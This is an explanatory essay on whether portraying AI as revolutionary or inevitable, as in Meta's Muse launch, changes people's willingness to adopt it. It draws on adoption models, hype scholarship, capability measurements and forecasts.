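# How marketing presents AI as revolutionary, and whether that changes people's willingness to use it

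## What companies claim about AI and what it means to adopt it

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) often advertise a view of the future along with their products' features. They claim that AI will soon fundamentally change life and work, and that sensible people will start using it now. Researchers in marketing, psychology and human-computer interaction have studied whether such claims make people more willing to buy, use or trust AI products. Their findings depend a good deal on which of these outcomes they measured and how.

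Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, defined artificial intelligence for survey respondents in Switzerland as computer software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions. Generative AI is the kind that produces new material on request, such as text, images or computer code. Baumann and colleagues supplied a definition because no single one is generally accepted, and they added examples, including Amazon's Alexa and the systems that steer self-driving cars. Without this guidance, a respondent thinking of a voice assistant may answer the same question differently from one thinking of software that spends money on its own.

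### The launch of Muse

On 8 September 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, released Muse, an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks for a person). Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), mixes quite different kinds of statements.

Some of Meta's statements describe what Muse does now. It can send an email, book travel, fill out forms in a web browser and pay through a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Anyone who installs the app can check this. Meta also used the present tense for a stronger claim, that Muse "gets better results with less effort", for instance by selling a car for more, but gave no figures. Other statements describe things Muse could not yet do at launch. Meta said that the agent would come "soon" to its AI glasses, and that later in the year it would offer a version that encrypts all of a person's data with a key that only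 that person holds. Customers will be able to tell whether Meta keeps these promises.

Near the end, Meta called personal superintelligence "one of the most transformative technologies of a lifetime" and Muse a first step towards it. Meta gave no date for this, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the claim. It then gently invited people to use Muse, saying it is available on phones and on the web and is free for most of what people need.

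The sentence about superintelligence summarizes a longer argument by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), he had touted Muse as a key next step in a recent 6,500-word manifesto, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. In it, he wrote that people will be able to use superintelligence "beyond human capacity" within the next few years, and that everyone will have an agent working for them around the clock. He described a choice between superintelligence controlled by a few institutions and superintelligence for everybody, and said that Meta stands for the second, while most other laboratories build for companies and governments.

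This is a marketing narrative, a story told to sell a product. Unlike a list of features, it describes what is happening in the world and what part the product and the buyer play in it. In this story, superintelligence is arriving, Muse is how ordinary people get their share of it, and people who install Muse help shape the future. A marketing narrative may be true and sincerely told.

Framing is a narrower device that presents the same facts so that some aspects stand out and others recede. Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and Meta presented this as evidence that people stay in control. A critic could say the same feature lets the software spend its owner's money after one careless tap. Experimenters can vary a frame while holding the facts constant, but when they add a narrative they usually add claims as well, so any difference in response may come from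 the story or from the extra information.

### What counts as adoption

Researchers measure whether people take up a product in several ways that are easy to confuse. Willingness to adopt is a person's stated readiness to buy or use something. Researchers measure it before any use, typically by asking a question such as "How likely would you be to use this?" with a scale from 1 to 7. Purchase requires money, so it captures very little of the adoption of a product like Muse, since most users pay nothing. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans instead to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

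Trial means using a product at least once, and continued use means still using it after a set period. The early figures for Muse show how much the two can differ. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026), the research firm Sensor Tower estimated 10.2 million American downloads within 40 days of the launch but put retention after seven days at 30%. Meta itself counted more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada who had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The headline of Osmonbekov's article described the same people as having "used" Muse. Setting up an account is close to a trial, but someone can do it without ever giving the agent a task.

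Even regular use has no single definition. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports, from internal data for the weeks after the launch, that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. By late October, Zuckerberg was saying that about a quarter of those who had set up Muse used it daily, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Meta's earnings call. These figures are compatible because they count different things at different dates, but a writer could choose among them to make Muse look like a triumph or a fad.

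Acceptance, in its narrow sense, is the judgment that using AI for a given purpose is permissible or welcome. People can make this judgment about AI that somebody else operates, as when a patient approves or disapproves of a hospital's diagnostic software. Many researchers use the word more broadly. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a statistical synthesis of earlier studies, combines favourable beliefs and feelings about AI, the decision to use it and the first use in one measure, which excludes routine use. Two papers on "acceptance" can therefore be about different things.

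Trust is the readiness to rely on a system or a company despite having something to lose if it fails. Baumann and colleagues distinguish trust from acceptance, which it may lead to. Trust is also hard to infer from behaviour. Сизов recounts that on the earnings call, Zuckerberg said people's willingness to connect Muse to their email and calendars was a sign that they trust its security. Connecting an inbox is some evidence of trust, since a person who does so has more to lose than one who downloads an app. But an agent can do little with email it cannot access, and some people may connect theirs despite misgivings because they want the work done.

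An imagined case shows how much the measures can differ. Ruth handles claims at an insurance company that requires its staff to draft letters with a chatbot. In a survey beforehand, she would have said she was unwilling to use one. Her employer pays for the chatbot, so she has bought nothing. She tried it on the first day because she had to, and a year later she still uses it every working day, so she would look like an enthusiast in usage statistics. She accepts it for routine letters but objects to using it to decide claims. She does not trust it, and she checks every figure before a letter goes out. Because her job requires the chatbot, an advertisement that made her more hopeful or more alarmed about AI would not change how much she uses it.

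### How a narrative could change the decision to use a product

The most familiar account of how people come to use a new system is the technology acceptance model, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis proposed in 1989. In the model, two beliefs predict whether a person intends to use a system, and that intention predicts use. The first is perceived usefulness, the belief that the system would help them do their job better. The second is perceived ease of use, the belief that using it would take little effort. Perceived ease of use makes a system more attractive in itself and also raises its perceived usefulness, because people can put the effort they save on operating the system into their work.

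The word "perceived" makes the model relevant to marketing. Before people try a product, their beliefs about it can come only from what they have seen and heard, and a company can change those beliefs without changing the product. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) described the launch as a bet that people will adopt agents more willingly if the agents are simpler to use and trustworthy. In its announcement, Meta appealed to ease of use by saying there is "no learning curve", and to usefulness by saying that Muse handles tasks for people.

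The larger story about superintelligence contains little information about how useful or easy to use today's product is, but it could still affect the decision to adopt it in at least three ways. It could raise perceived usefulness, if people infer that a product belonging to a historic technology must be capable, or that practicing with it now will benefit them later. It could change perceived risk, which Davis's original model leaves out and other researchers have since added. It could also change people's sense of what others are doing. Many sentences in Zuckerberg's essay begin "Everyone will have", and a reader who believes them may feel that not using AI means falling behind. In 2000, Davis and Viswanath Venkatesh included social pressure in an extended version of the model, which also distinguishes voluntary use from the kind that Ruth's employer requires.

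These routes can affect intention in opposite directions. A reader who comes to believe that Muse is an early form of superintelligence may think it more useful and, for the same reason, more dangerous to let into a bank account. If the two changes are about equal, they cancel out, and a researcher who measures only intention will wrongly conclude that the story had no effect. Studies that measure the beliefs separately can detect both effects.

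The model may also not suit AI. Li and colleagues class it with theories that treat technology as a tool, whose users weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. They argue that such theories may be inadequate for systems that act on their own, so they draw on research into how people respond to computers as if they were other people. On that view, how human a system appears and how much control its user keeps both matter. The objection partly applies to Muse, which talks like a friend on WhatsApp and can negotiate on its owner's behalf. The basic point about marketing still holds, though, because a seller can also influence whether buyers think of a product as a tool or as an agent.

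### Stated intentions, behaviour and random assignment

Many experiments on these questions take place online and use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a product or situation. Participants might read about an AI travel assistant, for example, and then rate how likely they would be to use it. The method is cheap and lets researchers change one sentence at a time. Its weakness is that participants can say they would use a product without having to pay for it, hand over a password, or give up the website where they now book their holidays. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. And they answer within minutes of reading the message, when its effect is probably strongest.

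Stated intentions are still useful evidence. Li and colleagues follow a long tradition in psychology in treating a favourable attitude as a precursor of intention and behaviour. If everybody overstates their willingness by the same amount, a comparison between two versions of a text is still valid, but it becomes unreliable when the text itself changes how much people overstate. A stirring passage about the future may make people want to sound open-minded without making them any more likely to install an app. Behaviour is better evidence because it takes effort, though a free download takes little, and use that an employer demands is almost no evidence of what the user wants.

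Download figures alone do not show why people downloaded Muse. EconoTimes reported a Sensor Tower estimate that Meta devoted 39% of its advertising spending to Muse in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September. The app was also free, and people could reach it through WhatsApp. Any of these might explain the downloads, even if the story about superintelligence had no effect. Comparing people who believe the story with people who don't would not isolate its effect either, because those who already like AI are probably readier both to believe it and to download the app. It is also hard to identify a cause by repeating a survey at a later date. Baumann and colleagues questioned one Swiss sample in early 2022 and another in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT was released in between, but many other events in those 17 months could also have affected the answers.

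Random assignment deals with this problem. When researchers assign messages at random, the groups are alike on average in age, income, enthusiasm and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the message. For Muse, an experimenter could show half of the participants Meta's announcement as published and the other half a copy without the passage on superintelligence, then count who installs the app and who still uses it a month later. This would isolate the effect of that passage on people who have already heard a great deal about AI. It could not measure the effect of years of such talk, because there is no unexposed group for comparison. Randomisation also does not improve the outcome measure, so a randomised vignette study gives good evidence only about what people say they would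 do.

Researchers commonly express the size of such a difference as d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose participants who read the full announcement rate their willingness to use Muse at 4.5 out of 7 on average, those who read the shortened copy average 4.2, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1.5. Then d = (4.5 − 4.2) / 1.5 = 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of those who read the full version score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the passage made no difference. A negative d would mean that the passage made people less willing to use Muse on average.

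Because d has no units, researchers can use it to compare experiments that used different scales. Li and colleagues, for example, gathered 287 effect sizes of this kind from 136 studies for their synthesis. Reporting d also helps prevent readers from mistaking a statistically significant difference for a large one, as they often do. Significance means only that chance alone would seldom produce a difference at least that large. With 10,000 participants in two equal groups, a d of 0.05 would normally be statistically significant, but on the scale in the example it would amount to less than a tenth of a point.

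## The claim that AI is revolutionary

A revolutionary claim is a claim that AI will change life or work fundamentally rather than gradually. Meta made one when it called personal superintelligence one of the most transformative technologies of a lifetime. "Revolutionary" can refer to a large technical advance, a large change in society, or a large change for the person deciding whether to use the product. Companies often don't specify which they mean, and evidence for one is usually weak evidence for the others.

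A technology can be revolutionary in one of these three senses but not the others. The shipping container required little new engineering, yet it transformed world trade. An app that describes what is in front of a phone's camera may greatly change a blind person's day without changing the rest of society. And an AI system could solve a famous problem in mathematics without making any difference to someone who wants help with a tax return.

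The best-known evidence of a technical advance comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

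METR's chart of this trend has become famous. According to *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, people who post the chart online often imply, or say outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart alone cannot support that claim, because whether firms replace their staff also depends on what the software costs, who is responsible for its mistakes, and how much of a job consists of tasks that someone can hand over whole.

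Even the technical claim depends on where researchers measure AI's capabilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of how long a task AI can complete with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates, which he based on the models' general benchmark scores, were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam still calls the real capabilities impressive, but he argues that work inside a company is messier than a benchmark.

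None of these figures shows whether Muse will get a better price for a used car, as Meta suggested it would. Testing that would mean comparing the prices of similar cars sold with and without it. Muse could succeed or fail at this whether or not AI ever transforms society.

### What counts as hype

Critics often dismiss claims that AI is revolutionary as hype. Hype is promotion that circulates widely and raises expectations beyond what the available evidence supports. By this definition, an extravagant promise made to a single customer is not hype, and neither is a bold claim that spreads around the world but is supported by evidence. Scholars define hype differently, however, and their definitions affect which claims about AI count as hype.

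In *Notes on Hype*, the communication scholar Devon Powers (2012) defines hype as a state of anticipation that arises as promotion circulates and that results in "a crisis of value". She counts almost anything as promotion, including news stories and fans' recommendations, and the value at stake may be money, reputation or attention. One of her examples is Black Kids, a band from Florida that won glowing reviews in 2007 with four recorded songs and no record contract. A music-industry blog soon protested that the hype must be stopped. In Powers's account, hype can develop without anyone lying, since it begins as ordinary positive publicity and turns into something else as people pass it on and interpret it. Because her definition depends on a disappointment that may not have happened yet, it is of limited help to someone deciding whether to believe an advertisement.

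In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how chatbots became famous, Bareis (2026) builds on Powers's definition but adds conditions. He describes hype as a social process in which people use emotion to stage and circulate an attractive promise of future value, and the promise must be implausible and exaggerated for opportunistic reasons. He also disputes that hype ends in a loss of value, since money changes hands and somebody always profits, even when the excitement fades. An inflated market forecast in a consultancy's table might fall outside his definition because it lacks emotional staging, although it would meet the broader definition above.

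Bareis draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to distinguish hype from lying. A liar cares about the truth because he wants to hide it, whereas Frankfurt's "bullshitter" does not care whether what he says is true. Bareis thinks people who drive hype are like the bullshitter. Under Bareis's definition, an observer can identify hype while it is happening, but only by judging what is plausible and what the speaker's motives are, which are both difficult. For example, Zuckerberg may believe every word of his essay on superintelligence, and an outsider has little way of finding out.

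Other writers think new technologies need hype. Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) report in *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising* that some marketing scholars believe an innovation has to attract attention, funding and allies to compete. AI itself is an example. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 as a provocative label that would attract attention and money to a summer workshop, according to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026). No machine of the time came close to fitting the label, but the field that took the name eventually produced the systems now on sale.

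The argument that inventors need hype is easy to overrate, because people remember the technologies that succeeded and forget the equally hyped ones that failed. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs but often does not, and that it always benefits some people while harming others. Even if inventors need hype, that is no reason for a customer to believe it. An investor who backs twenty companies can do well when one succeeds, but a customer who buys one disappointing product has lost the money.

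Belsunces Gonçalves also describes "deep hype", which promises a transformation so distant and vague that nobody can check it now. His example is artificial general intelligence, a system that could perform any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype tends to be short-lived because the product arrives and people try it. Meta's undated claim about personal superintelligence fits the description of deep hype, but its promise of encryption later in the year does not.

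### Puffery, forecasts and falsehoods

Hype overlaps with several other kinds of statement, including puffery, which is vague praise that the law treats as too unspecific to be false. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a Microsoft advertisement with the slogan "the best Windows ever", which no test could refute because nobody has said what "best" means. They use the term more loosely than lawyers do, and also apply it to a claim by Jasper, a company that sells an AI writing assistant, that it makes users "10x more efficient". A researcher could test this claim by timing people with and without the assistant.

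An honest forecast about AI can be as bold as any marketing slogan. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human ones without any AI. The forecasters assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, admitted that their modelling might contain errors, and asked readers to correct them. They also disclosed that the most bullish of them had previously put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at 50%. The forecast may be wrong, but it is specific enough for readers to see what would disprove it. It can still feed hype if other people repeat it without its conditions, and the post's own headline, which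 says that the "intelligence explosion" looks set to happen in 2027 after all, is blunter than its text.

If a company calls its product "AI-powered" when it runs on much simpler software, the claim is already false when the company makes it, and some companies have faced lawsuits over such claims. A false claim is also hype if it spreads widely enough. Many advertisements mix several kinds of statement, so it makes more sense to assess each sentence than to judge the whole advertisement.

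### The hype cycle

The most popular account of how hype develops is the hype cycle, from the research and consulting firm Gartner. In Powers's summary of a book about the cycle by Jackie Fenn and Mark Raskino, something first draws the attention of the press and industry to an innovation. Expectations then climb to a peak as journalists convey the excitement and people feel they must join in or fall behind. When results are slow to come, the press turns to the technology's problems and interest sinks into a "trough of disillusionment". In Gartner's full version, understanding then gradually improves until the technology is in productive use. Fenn and Raskino believe the cycle can be used to predict as well as describe, and advise managers to use it to decide when to adopt a technology.

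Gartner's 2024 report placed generative AI near the end of the hype cycle's peak and approaching the trough. According to the cycle, enthusiasm should then have given way to disappointment, but two years later, millions of people set up Muse accounts within weeks of its launch. It is hard to see what would count against the model if its defenders can reply that the trough came for only some uses of AI, or that it is still to come.

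Belsunces Gonçalves collects other objections, including that the cycle is a folk theory, is too simple, and can mislead people who rely on it. The most serious one for AI comes from Andrea Ballatore and Simone Natale, cited by Zhu and colleagues, who suggest that fascination and scepticism may always be present together rather than alternate. November 2026 fits their description well. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts on the 10th, and on the 21st Naam published his argument that such forecasts bear little resemblance to real work. Both had a substantial readership. A single curve that puts "AI" at one point at a time cannot represent this disagreement or help a reader decide which side is right.

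### What company advertisements contain

Zhu and colleagues studied how companies promote AI in video. They chose 29 generative AI products of interest to people in creative work, including ChatGPT, the image generator Adobe Firefly and the AI Pin, a wearable device from the startup Humane. They collected 53 YouTube videos published between August 2022 and July 2024, nearly all from the companies themselves. They favoured launches, trailers and introductions with many views, and excluded tutorials and influencers' advertisements.

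The research team cut the videos into 248 units and labelled the words, images and persuasive techniques in each. One researcher drafted 67 codes from the first 20 videos. The team merged these into 53, and the same researcher applied them to the rest. The team then discussed the codes and sorted them into six patterns of hype and four of responsible communication. A video counts towards a pattern if it has any of its codes, so one video can count towards several patterns.

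| Kind | Pattern | Videos (of 53) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Mystify AI | 50 | Obscuring how the product works, inflating its performance, omitting risks, calling it magic |
| Hype | Democratise AI | 23 | Promising that anyone can use it, that it extends human abilities, or that it frees people from dull work |
| Hype | Prophesy AI | 16 | Announcing a transformed future, or presenting unfinished features as breakthroughs |
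| Hype | Anthropomorphise AI | 15 | Describing the product as a partner, assistant or companion |
| Hype | AI Washing | 11 | Likening it to ChatGPT, comparing it unfairly with older tools, or offering it for every task |
| Hype | Fearmongering | 8 | Suggesting that people without it will miss out or become obsolete |
| Responsible | Simplify User Understanding | 18 | Defining the product precisely and explaining it at a steady pace |
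| Responsible | Disclose Technical Details | 17 | Explaining the mechanism or showing real operation and settings |
| Responsible | Present Authenticity | 17 | Showing unaltered output or the real interface, or stating safety limits |
| Responsible | Focus on Functionality | 11 | Describing what the product does without stressing that it uses AI |

Sixteen videos carry a code for obscuring how the product works, the same number as announce a revolution ("Prophesy AI"). The total for "Mystify AI" is 50 largely because the category also includes a code for lacking a notice about matters such as copyright or medical use. The researchers applied this code to every video without such a notice, and 45 of the 50 carry it. Without that code, the total would fall to 27.

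A missing notice may well leave viewers less informed, but it does not make a product seem mysterious. Advertisements for ordinary software may omit just as much, and the study included none for comparison. Concealment is clearer in Stability AI's video for its animation software, which showed striking results without the instructions that had produced them, and in the names "magic video" and "magic design", which the design company Canva gave to its functions.

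Zhu and colleagues coded only three videos as claiming "revolutionary change". One was from the AI search company Perplexity, which drew an analogy with great inventions in human history. Ten contain looser references to a new era, innovation or novelty. The "Prophesy AI" category also includes modest remarks, such as the one by Notion, a maker of note-taking software, that its AI features were in an early test version and "this is just the beginning". The grandest claims about AI may therefore be more common in executives' essays than in product videos, though Zhu and colleagues did not study essays.

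Most of the videos mix hype with responsible communication. In one for Jasper, a woman meets a deadline and wins a promotion with the help of a small robot, which the researchers coded as both humanlike and fear-inducing. The same video shows specific uses for the product, but it also promises original text "without plagiarizing anything", although the system learned from the internet. In contrast, OpenAI's introduction to its video generator Sora gives a limit of 60 seconds and says that the clips are unmodified. Companies seldom mentioned lost jobs, inequality or environmental harm, even when they promised to transform society.

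The hype patterns varied little over the two years. This is some evidence against the hype cycle, but it isn't conclusive, since sellers have reason to stay enthusiastic after the press and the public have lost enthusiasm.

The study covers English-language videos about tools for creative work, mostly from Western companies. Its categories rest on interpretation, so another team might have sorted the same videos differently. The videos also predate agents like Muse. More importantly for adoption, Zhu and colleagues did not measure the videos' effect on viewers. They conclude that some of these strategies "effectively generate interest and adoption", but a count of what advertisements contain cannot establish that. Companies may repeat a technique because it works or because their competitors use it.

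### Technical words that promise more

A company can also raise expectations with technical terms that its engineers routinely use. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker uses a term with a narrow technical definition in a way that evokes its richer everyday meaning, and can fall back on the technical definition if someone objects.

One example from LaCroix and colleagues is "reasoning". In an influential paper, Jason Wei and other researchers had language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. They left open whether the models were "actually" reasoning, yet they claimed in their title that the technique elicits reasoning, and developers have since presented "reasoning capabilities" as a strength of their models. A customer may take this to mean that the product thinks a problem through as a careful colleague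 would. LaCroix and colleagues suggest replacing the term with "multi-step pattern completion over learned representations".

In everyday use, an "agent" has intentions and can bear responsibility for what it does. In the technical sense, it is a model that runs in a loop, producing text, calling other software and storing the results until it meets a stopping condition. Meta can call Muse an agent in the technical sense while many customers understand the word in its everyday sense.

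In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott was already criticising colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, and so assumed what they still had to show. He suggested that they use a meaningless name such as G0034 instead, and then see whether they could convince anybody that the part implemented some aspect of understanding.

LaCroix and colleagues count a misleading use of a technical term as glosslighting if the speaker could foresee the misunderstanding, as when a specialist's term appears in an advertisement, even if the speaker did not intend to deceive. Glosslighting can therefore be identified without guessing at motives, which makes it easier to identify than hype in Bareis's sense. This criterion also makes the category very wide. LaCroix and colleagues include "learning", "attention" and "knowledge" in their list of suspect terms, and they acknowledge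 that "agent" has a long and legitimate technical history.

Plainer substitutes for words like "understands" can mislead too. A customer who hears that a system does "pattern completion" is unlikely to guess that it can finish a programming task that takes a skilled person more than a day. It may be more useful to ask what an everyday word leads the customer to expect. If Meta said that Muse understands a person's calendar, the customer could check whether it detects clashing appointments. But passing that check would give no reason to think that Muse cares about a missed anniversary, or that anyone could hold it responsible for one.

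### Bold claims that came true

Some claims that once sounded like hype have held up, at least in part. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI greatly speeds up AI research. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR has since estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If its central estimates are right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

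The scenario looks far too optimistic about the length of tasks AI can complete. Naam calculates that, at a success rate of 80%, it implies task lengths 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Both comparisons may be correct, because they concern different things. A research team can work much faster by giving AI many short tasks, even if it cannot yet give AI a month-long project. Anyone who says that *AI 2027* "came true" or "failed" therefore has to specify which claims they mean.

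Whether a bold claim that came true can still count as hype depends on the definition. Powers requires a crisis of value, so a promise that its makers keep in full would normally not qualify. Bareis's test is whether the promise was exaggerated and implausible, and he does not say what follows if it comes true anyway. Under the definition based on available evidence, the answer depends on what people knew when they made the claim. Suppose two executives predicted in early 2025 that AI would be able to do a full day's programming by the end of 2026. One had studied measurements of past progress and gave a range of dates, while the other had seen no data and was trying to raise money. METR's results have borne out both predictions, but only the second was hype, and only if it circulated widely. By the same reasoning, a careful forecast does not become hype because it fails.

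People should still consider past successful predictions when they judge new ones. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures, seemingly from 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models. A critic who had assumed steady progress would have called some accurate forecasts implausible. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that artificial general intelligence is not technically feasible, but this is also a prediction and might prove wrong. Definitions of hype that rely on implausibility therefore depend on how well the critic judges what is likely.

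A true claim about the most advanced models may not support a claim about a consumer product. Code and mathematics are unusual because a computer can often check the answers, for example by verifying a suitably written proof line by line. Developers can use such checks to reward a model automatically for success during training, a method called reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in both fields. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

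METR's own results give some support to that caution. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many errands people might give Muse involve both details that can be checked and choices that call for judgment. For example, software can confirm that it has booked a hotel for the right dates, but not that a family with a toddler will enjoy the stay.

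Reliability also matters. METR's main measure describes tasks that a model completes half the time, a success rate few people would accept from a travel agent. Even a much higher rate may disappoint when a trip depends on several bookings. If an assistant has an 80% chance of making each of five bookings correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is about 33% (0.8⁵). A programmer can easily run code again after a failure, but a traveller may not discover a mistake until reaching the hotel.

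Progress in the most advanced models gives buyers some indication of how a product may improve. If models keep improving at the pace METR reports, and Meta builds those improvements into the version of Muse its customers use, someone who finds Muse clumsy now has good reason to try it again in six months. The prospect of improvement does not make the current version any better at booking a hotel.

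## The claim that AI is inevitable

Someone who finds an AI agent clumsy today can wait for a better version, and if models keep improving quickly, the wait may be short. Companies that want customers now often respond by claiming that AI is inevitable, meaning that it will spread whatever people choose and they can only decide when to join. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) describes how advocates tell firms that they will fall behind without generative AI, and tell teachers that students who cannot use it will struggle to find jobs.

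When a seller aims it at a buyer, the full argument runs as follows:

1. AI will spread whatever anyone does.
2. Whoever waits will fall behind.
3. This product is the way in.
4. Therefore, adopt this product now.

Sellers rarely state all of this explicitly. When Zuckerberg writes that everyone will have an agent, he claims only that AI will spread, and readers may infer the rest. Some of the advertisements that Zhu and colleagues studied go further and play on the fear of being left behind.

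### What exactly is inevitable

The claim that AI is inevitable can mean that somebody will eventually build more capable systems, that most people or firms will use AI, that everyone in a particular trade will, or that the person reading the advertisement will. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because evidence for one may only weakly support another.

German tax advice shows that workers can remain in demand even when computers could do their work. A research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency rates every core task of a tax clerk as something a computer could already do. Yet *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports that there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed clerk in 2023. Employers explained that clients want confidentiality and a person to talk to, and that some still hand over a year's receipts in a box. German law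 also reserves certain filings for licensed advisers. Most advisers nevertheless planned to adopt AI, so they seem likely to use it rather than be replaced by it.

AI use also varies widely between industries. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, found that about 28% of Italian firms with at least 20 employees used AI in 2025. The share was 48% in real estate and other services but 13% in textiles, clothing and footwear. Most firms that used AI did so experimentally or in a limited way.

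Other people's decisions can make AI hard for an individual to avoid. Ruth, the imagined insurance worker from earlier, had no choice about the chatbot once her employer required it. If a clinic accepted bookings only through an AI agent, its patients would be in a similar position. But the employer and the clinic could each decide differently.

### Whether AI will spread regardless

Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops along a fixed path and drives social change, whatever people want. There are historical reasons to doubt it. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had only about 100. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, some commentators thought human cloning was bound to follow. Many countries banned it, and nobody has credibly shown that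 a cloned child exists.

Eisikovits gives the smartphone as an example. Over 15 years, phones and social media came to seem a fact of life, until evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health led school districts across the United States to ban phones. The bans show that people can restrict a technology after it has spread, but they are weaker evidence that people can stop it from spreading, since most of those teenagers still have a phone at home.

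Defenders of the inevitability claim can reply that AI is unlike reactors or cloning. A reactor takes years to build and needs a site, whereas a company can offer a new model to millions of people within days. Human cloning had few potential customers, while AI is useful to almost any office. Many developers in several countries are competing, so if one stops, the others can carry on. Capabilities have also kept rising, and METR's time horizons now double every few months. Use is rising too. Cullen and colleagues found that the share of Italian firms using AI grew by about half a percentage point a year between 2018 and 2020, but by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. Eisikovits relied partly on a July 2024 report that AI had had almost no economic impact, and a report that old is poor evidence about AI now.

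This reply makes a strong case that AI will become more capable and that many more people will use it, but not that this will happen whatever anyone does. Capabilities have risen because companies chose to spend enormous sums on chips and researchers, and investors chose to fund those companies. An event can be very likely because people will choose it. Most people in Paris will almost certainly eat dinner tonight, but that does not mean they have no choice about it, let alone that they must eat at a particular restaurant.

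Competition between developers is a more serious obstacle to choice. *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech* (Tacheva, Appedu and Wright, 2024) quotes a common version of this reasoning: "If we don't do it, someone else will". One company or country that holds back may change little, but several could agree on limits. Eisikovits complains that talk of a race makes people overlook this possibility, for instance in military AI. Such agreements are hard to reach and enforce, which is a reason to expect AI to spread, but it doesn't make that spread inevitable.

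### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A forecast about technology can affect what it predicts, and researchers in the sociology of expectations study how this happens. Early publications in the field include *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) and an editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). Brown and Michael argue that promises about the future supply much of the momentum for new technologies, especially when a product still needs investment and nobody has shown that it is useful.

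Investors who believe that a technology will dominate may fund companies that develop it. Students may then train for jobs in those companies, and other firms may build products that work with the technology. All this can make the technology better and more convenient, so more people use it and the prediction that it would dominate looks correct.

Computer chips are a well-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to plan around the prediction because a firm that fell behind risked selling an outdated product, and this planning helped to maintain the pace.

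However, belief in a technology is not enough to make it succeed if the product disappoints. AT&T launched the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, as a commercial service in 1970. The company had high hopes and plenty of money, but few customers wanted one. Forecasts can also provoke opposition that makes them less likely to come true, as predictions of human cloning did.

If AI spreads partly because people expect it to, its spread depends on what they believe and do. Executives who call AI inevitable may be helping it spread, but if so, they are wrong that it will spread regardless of what people believe and do.

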